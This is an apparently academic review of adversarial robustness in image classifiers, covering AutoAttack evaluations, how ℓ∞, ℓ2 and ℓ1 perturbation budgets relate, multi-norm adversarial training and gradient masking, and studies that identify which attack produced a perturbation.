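Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks that did not use randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one network. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original researchers had used a version of PGD that needed much more computation, with 180 restarts.

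The individual attacks disagreed most on the weaker defences. The table compares the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with defences by four other groups, led by Atzmon, Pang, Chan and Xiao. It gives accuracy in per cent at ε = 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031:

| Defence | Unaltered | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
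| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The three gradient-based attacks give results within half a percentage point of each other on the PGD-trained network, but at least one attack fails badly on each of the others. Atzmon's network has such large logits that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient is zero, and Croce and Hein showed that dividing the logits by a constant makes PGD effective again. FAB found no adversarial examples on Xiao's network, where Square Attack was the strongest attack in the ensemble.

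Combining the attacks rarely lowered accuracy much more than the best single attack did. For the 46 networks in Croce and Hein's main results, the largest additional drop was 2.2 points. The benefit of combining them is that nobody has to know in advance which attack will work. Even the most dependable member, APGD with DLR, left accuracy up to 12 points higher than the best attack did on some networks, and APGD with cross-entropy left it up to 89 points higher.

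Square Attack was the strongest member of the ensemble, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks. By the second warning sign, this suggests that gradients were partly misleading on these networks, including some that were adversarially trained. Such masking can occur under only one norm.

Croce and Hein also tested six networks that use randomness, three of them at two values of ε, and compared the nine results with published ones. For the other three networks, they averaged gradients over 20 random draws and left out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can undo them. AutoAttack lowered all nine published figures, seven by more than 10 points.

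AutoAttack's figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. For one MNIST network, a formal certificate also guarantees a lower bound of 93.32% at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these figures. Most networks have no useful certificate, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, therefore lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

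## Robustness in one norm and weakness in another (2017–2026)

AutoAttack combines attacks with different losses and search methods, but each run tests only one norm and one budget. A network can have high accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and almost none under ℓ1 attacks, and both figures can be correct because the two budgets allow different perturbed images.

### How the norm balls overlap

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and researchers usually limit perturbations to 8/255 under ℓ∞, 0.5 under ℓ2 and 12 under ℓ1. FGSM usually returns a perturbation at a corner of the ℓ∞ cube. Its ℓ2 size is (8/255)√3,072, or about 1.74, and its ℓ1 size is (8/255) × 3,072, or about 96, which is eight times the usual ℓ1 limit. An ℓ1 attack can reach its limit by changing just 12 values from 0 to 1, and each of those changes is about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit.

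| Perturbation | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Within which budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values move by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | ℓ∞ only |
| 12 values move by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | ℓ1 only |
| One value moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ℓ1 and ℓ2 |
| 250 values move by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.50 | 7.8 | All three |

Croce and Hein (2019) give the general condition in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. With d features, neither ball contains the other if the ℓ1 budget lies between the ℓ∞ budget and d times that budget, here between 0.031 and 96.4. Below that range, putting the whole ℓ1 change into one feature would not leave the ℓ∞ cube, and above it the ℓ1 ball would include every corner of the cube. They also attacked ordinary networks within each ball. None of the ℓ1 attack's adversarial examples lay in the ℓ∞ cube, and none of the ℓ∞ attack's lay in the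 ℓ1 ball. The balls do overlap, as the last row of the table shows, and the overlap may contain adversarial examples that the attacks did not return because nothing in their search favoured them.

### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, designed an attack for ℓ1 by adding one term to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

minimise c·f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂² over images x′ with pixel values from 0 to 1

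Setting β = 0 gives the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes many tiny changes because the squared ℓ2 term barely penalizes a tiny change to a pixel. The ℓ1 term adds a penalty of β per unit of change, however small the change is, so when β is positive the attack drops the least useful changes.

For the three-feature classifier with weights (4, −2, 1), if c is large enough for the attack to reach the boundary, β = 0 gives the perturbation (−0.267, +0.133, −0.067). At β = 0.2 the attack no longer changes the third feature, and the perturbation is (−0.3, +0.1, 0). From β = 0.7 upward it changes only the first feature, giving (−0.35, 0, 0). Across these three perturbations, the ℓ1 size falls from 0.47 to 0.40 and then 0.35, while the ℓ2 size rises from 0.31 to 0.32 and then 0.35.

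Carlini and Wagner's tanh variable did not work here, because raising β barely changed the result. Chen and colleagues instead follow each gradient step with a correction, which resets any pixel value that has moved by β or less and pulls every other value back by β. They compared the attack with others on CIFAR-10, using random target classes. All three attacks in the table reached their target every time:

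| Attack | Average ℓ1 size | Average ℓ2 size | Average ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 33.3 | 0.68 | 0.018 |
| Carlini–Wagner (ℓ2) | 13.6 | 0.39 | 0.044 |
| Elastic-net, smallest ℓ1 | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.17 |

Each attack has the smallest perturbations in its own norm, so the choice of norm decides which attack looks strongest.

### Was the test on Mądry's network fair?

Mądry and colleagues' group invited the public to attack its PGD-trained MNIST network, on the condition that no pixel moved by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, objected that this rule shut out attacks designed for other norms, and they dropped it. They made adversarial examples on three undefended networks with the same architecture and tested whether these transferred to the defended one. The table gives results for untargeted attacks on 1,000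 digits:

| Attack | Success | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| Elastic-net, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |

At κ = 50, the elastic-net attack succeeded as often as PGD with about a fifth as much total change. Sharma and Chen argued that its images also looked less distorted, even though some pixels had gone from black to white, and that ℓ∞ alone is therefore a poor measure of visible change. They supported this with example images and the smaller ℓ1 and ℓ2 sizes of the changes.

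Some researchers said the network had overfitted to ℓ∞. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, call this "somewhat unfair", because the network does what Mądry and colleagues trained it to do. They are right about the published accuracy, which was measured at 0.3, because the successful examples in the table changed some pixel by far more than that on average. Even the elastic-net examples at κ = 10 have average sizes above the MNIST budgets that later became common, 10 under ℓ1 and 2 under ℓ2. But Sharma and Chen's objection to the rule itself is still valid, since a real attacker has no reason to obey it.

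Enlarging the cube would not have solved the problem. When Sharma and Chen trained the same network against PGD at ε = 0.4 or more, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to about 11%, roughly what it would get by giving every digit the same label. At ε = 0.5 and above, this is unavoidable, because an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image.

### Why robustness to two norms can conflict

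Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data, no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Their example has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with a fixed probability of at least one half and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small number proportional to 1/√d.

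Suppose that x₀ is correct 95% of the time, and that there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. A classifier that uses only x₀ is 95% accurate. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.06 can't change its prediction, but an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 can always flip x₀, reducing its accuracy to zero. A classifier that adds up the weak features is 99.9% accurate. The ℓ1 attack hardly affects it, because the sum is typically around 300 in size and the attack can shift it by only 2. The ℓ∞ attack moves every weak feature by 0.06, so that each has the mean of the opposite class, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%.

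The proof shows that no combination of features avoids this trade-off. Suppose the ℓ∞ attack reverses the weak features of an input from class +1, and the ℓ1 attack reverses the strong feature of an input from class −1. The two altered inputs have the same distribution, with a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. If a classifier answers +1 for a share q of such inputs, it is right with probability q in the first case and 1 − q in the second. The same holds with the classes swapped, so its accuracies under these two attacks add up to exactly 1. The average can't exceed 50%, which a classifier that always gives the same answer also achieves.

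Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts. They acknowledge that the data in their proofs are much simpler than photographs, so the conflict may not be inevitable in practice. In their CIFAR-10 experiments the conflict was mild. With budgets of 4/255 under ℓ∞ and 7.8 under ℓ1, the best single-norm networks kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 66.2% under ℓ1. A network trained on both kinds of example kept 65.7% and 62.5%. Its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under both attacks, was 61.1%.

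### Masked gradients on MNIST

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found that part of the apparent robustness was due to gradient masking. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2. The Boundary Attack uses only the network's predicted labels, not its gradients or scores. In the last column, a digit counts as robust only if all three attacks fail on it.

| Training | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary Attack | All three |
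|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ examples | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| ℓ2 examples | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| Worst of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 75.7% | 71.8% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

Someone who tested only with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack would conclude that training for ℓ∞ gives better ℓ2 robustness than training for ℓ2.

The cause is the first layer of the ℓ∞-trained network, which has learned filters of the form max(a(xᵢ − 0.3), 0), with a > 0. Such a filter outputs zero until the pixel's value exceeds 0.3, and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.3 cannot raise a blank pixel above that. An ℓ2 attack can raise the pixel to 0.9, but the filter's derivative at 0 is zero, so the gradient barely indicates that doing so would help. The Carlini–Wagner loss keeps gradients from vanishing in the softmax but not in the first layer. Sharma and Chen had avoided this problem by taking their gradients from other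 networks.

The network trained on all three norms learned the same kind of filter. Its union accuracy was 52.4%, although separate networks were much more accurate on each norm. Training with strong gradient-based attacks had therefore caused the network to mask its gradients, which earlier researchers had thought impossible.

### Training for several norms

Tramèr and Boneh used two training methods that each run one attack per norm. The "max" method trains on whichever example has the highest loss, while "avg" trains on all of them. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) argued in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that separate attacks miss the worst perturbation in the combined region. At each iteration, their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), computes the gradient once, tries an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 step, projects each result onto its own ball, and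 continues from the one with the highest loss.

On MNIST, MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for max and 34.9% for avg. It also learned fewer threshold filters and lost less accuracy to gradient-free attacks. On CIFAR-10, union accuracy was 47.0% for MSD, 34.9% for max and 40.6% for avg.

The CIFAR-10 advantage over max did not last. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models*, trained a ResNet-18 with each method and measured accuracy at the usual three budgets:

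| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in turn | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

Max may have caught up because training used a better ℓ1 attack. The ℓ1 version of PGD is inefficient because its steepest step changes a single pixel value. Tramèr and Boneh's replacement, SLIDE, changes a small percentage of the values at each step. In the table, the ℓ1-trained network kept 59.5% accuracy under ℓ1. Maini and colleagues' own ℓ1-trained network kept only 7.9%, mostly because of attacks that use no gradients.

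The last row is Croce and Hein's method, which runs only one attack per batch and so takes a half to a third of the time. It never trains on ℓ2 examples, yet comes within about two points of the ℓ2-trained network under ℓ2. Linear classifiers suggest why. If a linear classifier withstands all perturbations within an ℓ∞ limit and all those within an ℓ1 limit, it also withstands any mixture that uses a fraction of one limit and the remaining fraction of the other. Those mixtures include every perturbation with an ℓ2 size up to about 0.6, whereas the two original sets alone guarantee only 0.22. Real networks come close to this behaviour. When Tramèr and Boneh mixed ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ perturbations with rotations on MNIST lowered accuracy much more, from 83.8% to 62.6%.

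Union accuracy is still low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, up from 15.21% and 35.84% for MSD. Union accuracy also depends on the chosen budgets. One of the two settings in *S2O* (2026) combines 2/255 under ℓ∞ with 0.5 under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ budget defines a cube whose corners are only 0.43 from its centre in ℓ2 distance. The whole cube therefore lies inside the ℓ2 ball, and a perfect ℓ2 attack would succeed on every image where an ℓ∞ attack does.

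### How concentrated ℓ1 perturbations need to be

Attacks designed for ℓ1 tend to make large changes to few pixels. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether the attacks need to do this. They fixed the ℓ1 budget at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and capped the change to any one pixel value, with caps from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each combination of three attacks and six undefended networks, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

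A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 cases. At the chosen caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while the largest change to any value fell by 80%. The 97% follows partly from the selection rule, so the size of the caps is more informative. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, an ℓ1 version of APGD succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. Under that cap, an attack has to change at least 1,275 values to use a full ℓ1 budget of 20, compared with a minimum of 20 values without it.

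The attack has to search under the cap from the start. When Shirian and colleagues ran APGD on CIFAR-10 without a cap and then trimmed its perturbations to 16/255, it succeeded on 46.7% of images, compared with 92.2% when it searched under the cap. For FMN, a minimum-norm attack, the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%. FMN stops close to the decision boundary, so almost any trimming would make it fail.

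In 11 of the 18 cases the chosen cap was 8/255 or lower, so the perturbations lie inside both the ℓ1 ball and the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ cube. This overlap therefore contains adversarial examples, at least on these undefended networks, although Croce and Hein's 2019 attacks never reached it. The separation Croce and Hein observed came from how each attack distributes the allowed perturbation across the image.

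On one ImageNet network, Shirian and colleagues' baseline, APGD without a cap, succeeded on 63.5% of images, compared with 78.8% when a cap of 32/255 was added. Any example allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search missed many examples within its budget.

The results differed on two networks adversarially trained for ℓ∞, where APGD fell below 95% of its uncapped success under every cap. This would make sense if such training removes most adversarial examples made of small, widespread changes and leaves those that need a few large ones. However, SLIDE kept at least 95% of its uncapped success on one of the two networks with a cap of 4/255. Success under an ℓ1 budget may therefore show that an ℓ∞-trained network is weak to sparse changes in particular, but it does not show this for an undefended network.

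### Reading a JSMA result beside an FGSM result

When JSMA turns a blank MNIST pixel fully on, the pixel changes by 1, which is four times the ε = 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used to test FGSM. The resulting image lies outside the cube that FGSM searched, so it isn't evidence that FGSM overstated accuracy at that ε. In the three-feature example, FGSM fails at ε = 0.15 because the boundary is 0.2 away under ℓ∞, while JSMA succeeds by lowering one feature by 0.6.

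If FGSM finds no adversarial example for an image within ε, a JSMA example shows that one exists only if no pixel has changed by more than ε. This can happen when the attacker uses small steps and limits the total change to each pixel, as Wiyatno and Xu did with a limit of 0.5. Comparisons of the two attacks should therefore report the ℓ∞ size of JSMA's perturbations as well as the number of changed pixels.

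JSMA is more directly relevant to claims of ℓ1 robustness. Since a pixel value can change by at most 1, changing k values produces a perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of at most k. Maini and colleagues chose to defend against ℓ1 attacks partly because an ℓ1 budget covers every ℓ0 perturbation of the same size. An adversarial MNIST example with 10 changed pixels therefore counts against a claim of robustness at an ℓ1 budget of 10.

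JSMA results also can't replace FGSM results for ranking networks. In 2021, Croce and Hein tested larger CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ0 attack and measured 7.3% accuracy after ℓ∞ training and 40.9% after ℓ1 training. The order was reversed for their smaller networks under ℓ∞ attack, with 48.1% accuracy after ℓ∞ training and 22.1% after ℓ1 training.

A network that resists JSMA may still be vulnerable to sparse changes. The threshold filters in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network make the derivatives that JSMA relies on nearly useless for blank pixels. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network in the same way and attacked it with an ℓ1 budget of 10. Its accuracy was 66.9% under SLIDE, which also needs gradients, but 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack, which does not.

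## Telling attacks apart by their perturbations (2021–2023)

Attacks designed for different norms produce different perturbations almost by definition. When Croce and Hein ran PGD under several norms, at most 7.4% of the ℓ1 perturbations also fell within the ℓ2 budget, and none of the ℓ2 perturbations fell within the ℓ1 budget. Measuring a perturbation in both norms would usually identify the attack that produced it.

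The outcome is harder to predict when attacks share a norm. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) suggest that very different algorithms might all arrive at similar perturbations, or that there might be so many adversarial examples that each algorithm finds ones the others rarely reach. To find out which, several groups trained a second classifier to identify the attack from the attacked image or its perturbation. They also had a practical aim, since DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted to identify an attacker's tools from the image alone.

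### FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner under ℓ2

Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, attacked three networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and used only those sets of attacked images that were effective at fooling the network. They then trained a small network to name the attack from the attacked image, without the original. With three attacks, guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table gives the range of accuracies across the three attacked networks when every attack used ℓ2:

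| Dataset | All attacks | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70–78% | 30–62% | 48–83% | 97–99% |
| MNIST | 66–78% | 91–99% | 61–80% | 44–63% |

Perturbation size may explain why FGSM was the easiest attack to recognise on CIFAR-10 and the hardest on MNIST. The ℓ2 version of FGSM takes a step of fixed length, here 1, 2 or 5. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, perturbations from DeepFool and their own attack averaged less than 1 on CIFAR-10, so FGSM's were probably the largest there. On MNIST, those from the other two attacks averaged 1.4 to 2.1, well within FGSM's range. Carlini and Wagner tested different networks, so this comparison is rough.

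When DeepFool and FGSM used ℓ∞ and the Carlini–Wagner attack still used ℓ2, accuracy in telling the attacks apart was 50–58% on CIFAR-10 and at least 99% on MNIST. Most of an MNIST image is blank, which probably makes even a faint change easy to detect.

Dotter and colleagues tried to rule out the effect of perturbation size by grouping examples with similar amounts of change, but the groups had too uneven a mix of attacks for them to draw a conclusion. Their classifier also failed to tell three values of ε apart for ℓ∞ FGSM on MNIST, scoring 32%, although the examples contained enough information to do so. With 20 values of ε, the classifier in *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2023) identified FGSM, its ε and the attacked network together for 98.9% of MNIST examples.

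### Adding the true perturbation

In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021), Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues tested how much the perturbation itself helps to identify the attack. They attacked four types of network on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. They used PGD, DeepFool, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of Carlini–Wagner, and adversarial patches, which change only a small square at a random position. PGD, the ℓ∞ Carlini–Wagner attack and the patches had the same ℓ∞ budgets of 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale.

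A ResNet-18 then had to name the attack or recognise that the image was unaltered. It received either the image alone, the image with its true perturbation, or the image with an estimate of the perturbation. The table gives its accuracy in per cent:

| | Image only, CIFAR-10 | Image only, Tiny ImageNet | With true perturbation, CIFAR-10 | With true perturbation, Tiny ImageNet | With estimate, CIFAR-10 | With estimate, Tiny ImageNet |
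|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 12.0 | 62.5 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.7 |
| PGD | 73.5 | 88.7 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DeepFool | 56.2 | 53.2 | 99.9 | 64.0 | 97.4 | 75.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 73.4 | 28.0 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 96.6 | 66.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | 33.4 | 24.2 | 71.6 | 92.7 | 74.1 | 57.7 |
| Patch | 58.4 | 73.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| All | 57.5 | 59.4 | 94.2 | 95.7 | 94.2 | 85.5 |

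Souri and colleagues concluded that each attack has a unique signature in its perturbations. The results for PGD and the patches support this, but even when given the true perturbation, the classifier missed 28% of the ℓ∞ Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 and 36% of the DeepFool examples on Tiny ImageNet.

Oddly, the classifier identified DeepFool on Tiny ImageNet more accurately with the estimated perturbation than with the true one. The estimate is computed from the attacked image, which the classifier received in both cases, so it can't add information. The classifier must therefore have failed to use some of the information available to it, which makes these accuracies lower bounds on how distinguishable the attacks are.

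The patch result is also weak evidence about adversarial regions, because most of the patched images were not adversarial examples. The attacked ResNet-50 still classified 79.0% of patched CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.0% of unaltered ones.

### Estimating the perturbation from the image

Someone who receives an attacked image x′ usually doesn't have the original to subtract from it. Souri and colleagues trained a network G to reconstruct the original, and subtracted the reconstruction instead:

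estimated perturbation = x′ − G(x′)

If an attack raises a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53 and G returns 0.51, the estimate for that pixel is 0.02 instead of 0.03. Training lowers a weighted sum of four losses:

- the difference in pixel values between the reconstruction and the original
- the difference between the features that a separate network, VGG16, extracts from each
- the cross-entropy of an ordinary image classifier on the reconstruction, using its answer on the original as the label
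- the error of the attack classifier, which receives the estimate together with x′

G has no shortcut from input to output, because a shortcut would make it easy to copy the perturbation into the reconstruction. Leaving out the second and third losses lowered accuracy in identifying the attack from 94.3% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.6% to 81.9% on Tiny ImageNet.

The reconstructions removed most of PGD's effect on CIFAR-10, raising the attacked ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.1% to 90.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 0.3% to 37.8%, compared with 65.1% for unaltered images. But the fourth loss trains G to make attacks easy to recognise, so G may add helpful traces that were not in the perturbation. High accuracy in identifying attacks therefore shows that the attacked images contain enough information to identify them, but not that G estimates the perturbation accurately.

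### Which parts of the network each attack affects

Souri and colleagues also asked whether the attacks affect the victim network differently, using a measure called parameter saliency. A convolutional network consists of layers of filters, each with its own weights. For filter k and image x, let gₖ(x) be the average absolute gradient of the loss with respect to that filter's weights. The filter's saliency is

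sₖ(x) = |gₖ(x) − μₖ| / σₖ

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of gₖ over a validation set. If gₖ averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an adversarial example gives 0.05, the saliency is 3. Early layers tend to have large gradients on every image, and this scaling removes that general effect.

They averaged the saliencies over images that the network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified afterwards. PGD, the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack and the patches mostly affected the final layers, DeepFool affected earlier ones, and the ℓ∞ Carlini–Wagner attack affected almost all layers. The profiles for PGD, ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner and patches had similar shapes but different heights. The patterns were broadly similar across the four types of network, though they varied more between the two datasets.

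None of the attack algorithms chooses a layer, although Souri and colleagues describe the attacks as targeting these layers. Saliency shows where changes to the weights would alter the loss unusually strongly or weakly, and it also depends on how far the example lies past the decision boundary. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient scales with 1 minus the correct class's probability, a factor that rises from 0.5 at the boundary to nearly 1 deep inside the wrong class. PGD kept raising the loss for 100 steps, while DeepFool stops at the first error, so part of the difference in height may come from the stopping rule. It is less clear why stopping early would shift the effect to earlier layers. Running PGD with and without early stopping, as Feinman and colleagues did with BIM, would help show how much the stopping rule contributes.

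### Seventeen classes of attack and budget

Nicholson and Emanuele's classifier predicted both the attack and its ε. They attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and kept only successful examples. FGSM, ℓ∞ PGD and Square Attack each used ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0–255 scale. ℓ2 PGD used four values of ε from 0.25 to 2, and a universal patch was the seventeenth class.

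A classifier trained on the true perturbations was right 99.4% of the time, while training on the attacked images gave an average of 54.8%, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points across four training runs. The perturbation can be estimated by compressing an attacked image as a JPEG and subtracting the result from the image, because JPEG compression discards fine detail, which includes much of a typical perturbation. These estimates gave an accuracy of 85.0%, even though the JPEG algorithm was not trained for the task. Compressed sensing, a more elaborate reconstruction method, gave only 55.4%.

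Most errors with JPEG residuals involved small budgets or ℓ2 PGD. After Nicholson and Emanuele added ℓ2 budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, accuracy fell to 72.1% with JPEG residuals but was still 97.2% with true perturbations. Many of the mistakes were in identifying ε rather than the attack.

They checked two possible shortcuts. The first was image quality, but a plot of two quality measures showed no obvious clusters by attack. This check is fairly weak, because a network can combine quality with other clues. The second was that each attack might produce particular wrong classes more often, but ℓ∞ PGD and Square Attack produced similar distributions of wrong answers. For example, both most often changed the prediction for images of "tench", a fish, to the same wrong class. So two attacks can leave recognisable perturbations and still push images into the same wrong class.

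### What a recognisable perturbation proves

Recognising an attack from its perturbation does not mean that its output lies in a separate part of the adversarial region, as the three-feature classifier shows. The smallest perturbation changes all three features by equal amounts under ℓ∞, all three by unequal amounts under ℓ2, and only one under ℓ1, so we can identify the norm from the pattern. But the boundary is flat, and all the misclassified points lie on one side of it. So if we extend each perturbation slightly, every point on the straight line between any two of the resulting adversarial examples is also misclassified.

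Similar clues exist in real images. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, PGD leaves many pixels at intermediate values, Square Attack changes square blocks, and a patch leaves the rest of the image untouched. A classifier could tell the attacks apart by these patterns without learning anything about the shape of the region. To test whether two attacks reach separate parts of the region, a researcher would need to look for paths between their outputs along which every image is misclassified. A straight path that leaves the region would not show that the parts are separate, because a curved path might still connect them.

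Perturbation size clearly matters when the classifier sees only the image. In *PRAT*, Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) trained a network to identify which of 13 attacks had altered an ImageNet photograph, and it was right 80.1% of the time. It recognised 74.9% of FGSM examples at ε = 2 and 94.5% at ε = 16. It often confused DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and NewtonFool, which Ambati and colleagues attribute to similar patterns and very faint perturbations. Faintness may be the larger cause, since Souri and colleagues' classifier identified DeepFool and ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10 with few errors when given the true perturbations.

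Which attacks resemble each other also depends on the data. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports 97% accuracy at identifying which of eight attacks had altered a record of network traffic. The classifier identified DeepFool, FGSM and PGD almost perfectly, and did worst on JSMA, both Carlini–Wagner attacks and HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's predictions. It could choose only among the eight attacks it was trained on.

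### Comparisons at the same norm and size

Using the same norm is not enough to remove size as a clue. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, separated FGSM from PGD, both under ℓ∞. But FGSM moved pixels by one to three brightness levels, while PGD took at least eight steps of one to three levels each. The closest comparisons match the budget as well:

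| Study | Attacks compared | Shared limits | Remaining clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dotter and colleagues | FGSM, DeepFool | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | Size and pattern |
| Goebel and colleagues | FGSM, PGD | ℓ∞ | Size and pattern |
| Souri and colleagues | PGD, Carlini–Wagner, patch | ℓ∞, three values of ε | ℓ2 size, sparsity and pattern |
| Guo and colleagues | FGSM, PGD | ℓ∞, 20 values of ε | ℓ2 size and pattern |
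| Nicholson and Emanuele | FGSM, PGD, Square Attack | ℓ∞, four values of ε | ℓ2 size and pattern |

Nicholson and Emanuele's result is the strongest of these. FGSM, PGD and Square Attack make up 12 of their 17 classes, so with an overall accuracy of 99.4%, the classifier can rarely have confused them. This shows that the three attacks produce different perturbations within the same budget. A stricter test would be to train the attack classifier after replacing every change with its sign and scaling all the perturbations to the same length.

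Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the similarity between attacks' perturbations instead of training a classifier to name the attacks. They ran BIM, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool on 200 ImageNet photographs and calculated the cosine of the angle between different attacks' perturbations of the same photograph, which ignores the perturbations' length. They used only the area covered by the object. On a single network, the average cosine for each pair of attacks was between 0.13 and 0.31, or angles of roughly 72 to 83 degrees. Random directions in so many dimensions would have a cosine very close to zero, so the attacks had something in common, but most of each perturbation was different.

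When Menn and colleagues averaged each attack's perturbations over 270 networks, the cosines rose to between 0.40 and 0.58. Also averaging over copies of the photographs with random noise added raised them to between 0.43 and 0.64. The averages looked like faint negatives of the object. People choosing from 20 classes identified the original class from BIM's averaged perturbations 80.7% of the time.

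They then set every change to +0.02 or −0.02 according to its sign, so that all three attacks' perturbations had the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size. Applied only to the object, these perturbations lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The three attacks therefore had similar effects at equal size, but each perturbation was an average over many networks, so we can't tell from this whether the attacks' original outputs would have been equally effective.

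Both of Nicholson and Emanuele's possibilities seem partly right. Different attacks change some of the same features of an image, but the details differ enough for a classifier to identify the attack. Averaging over networks removes many of those details.

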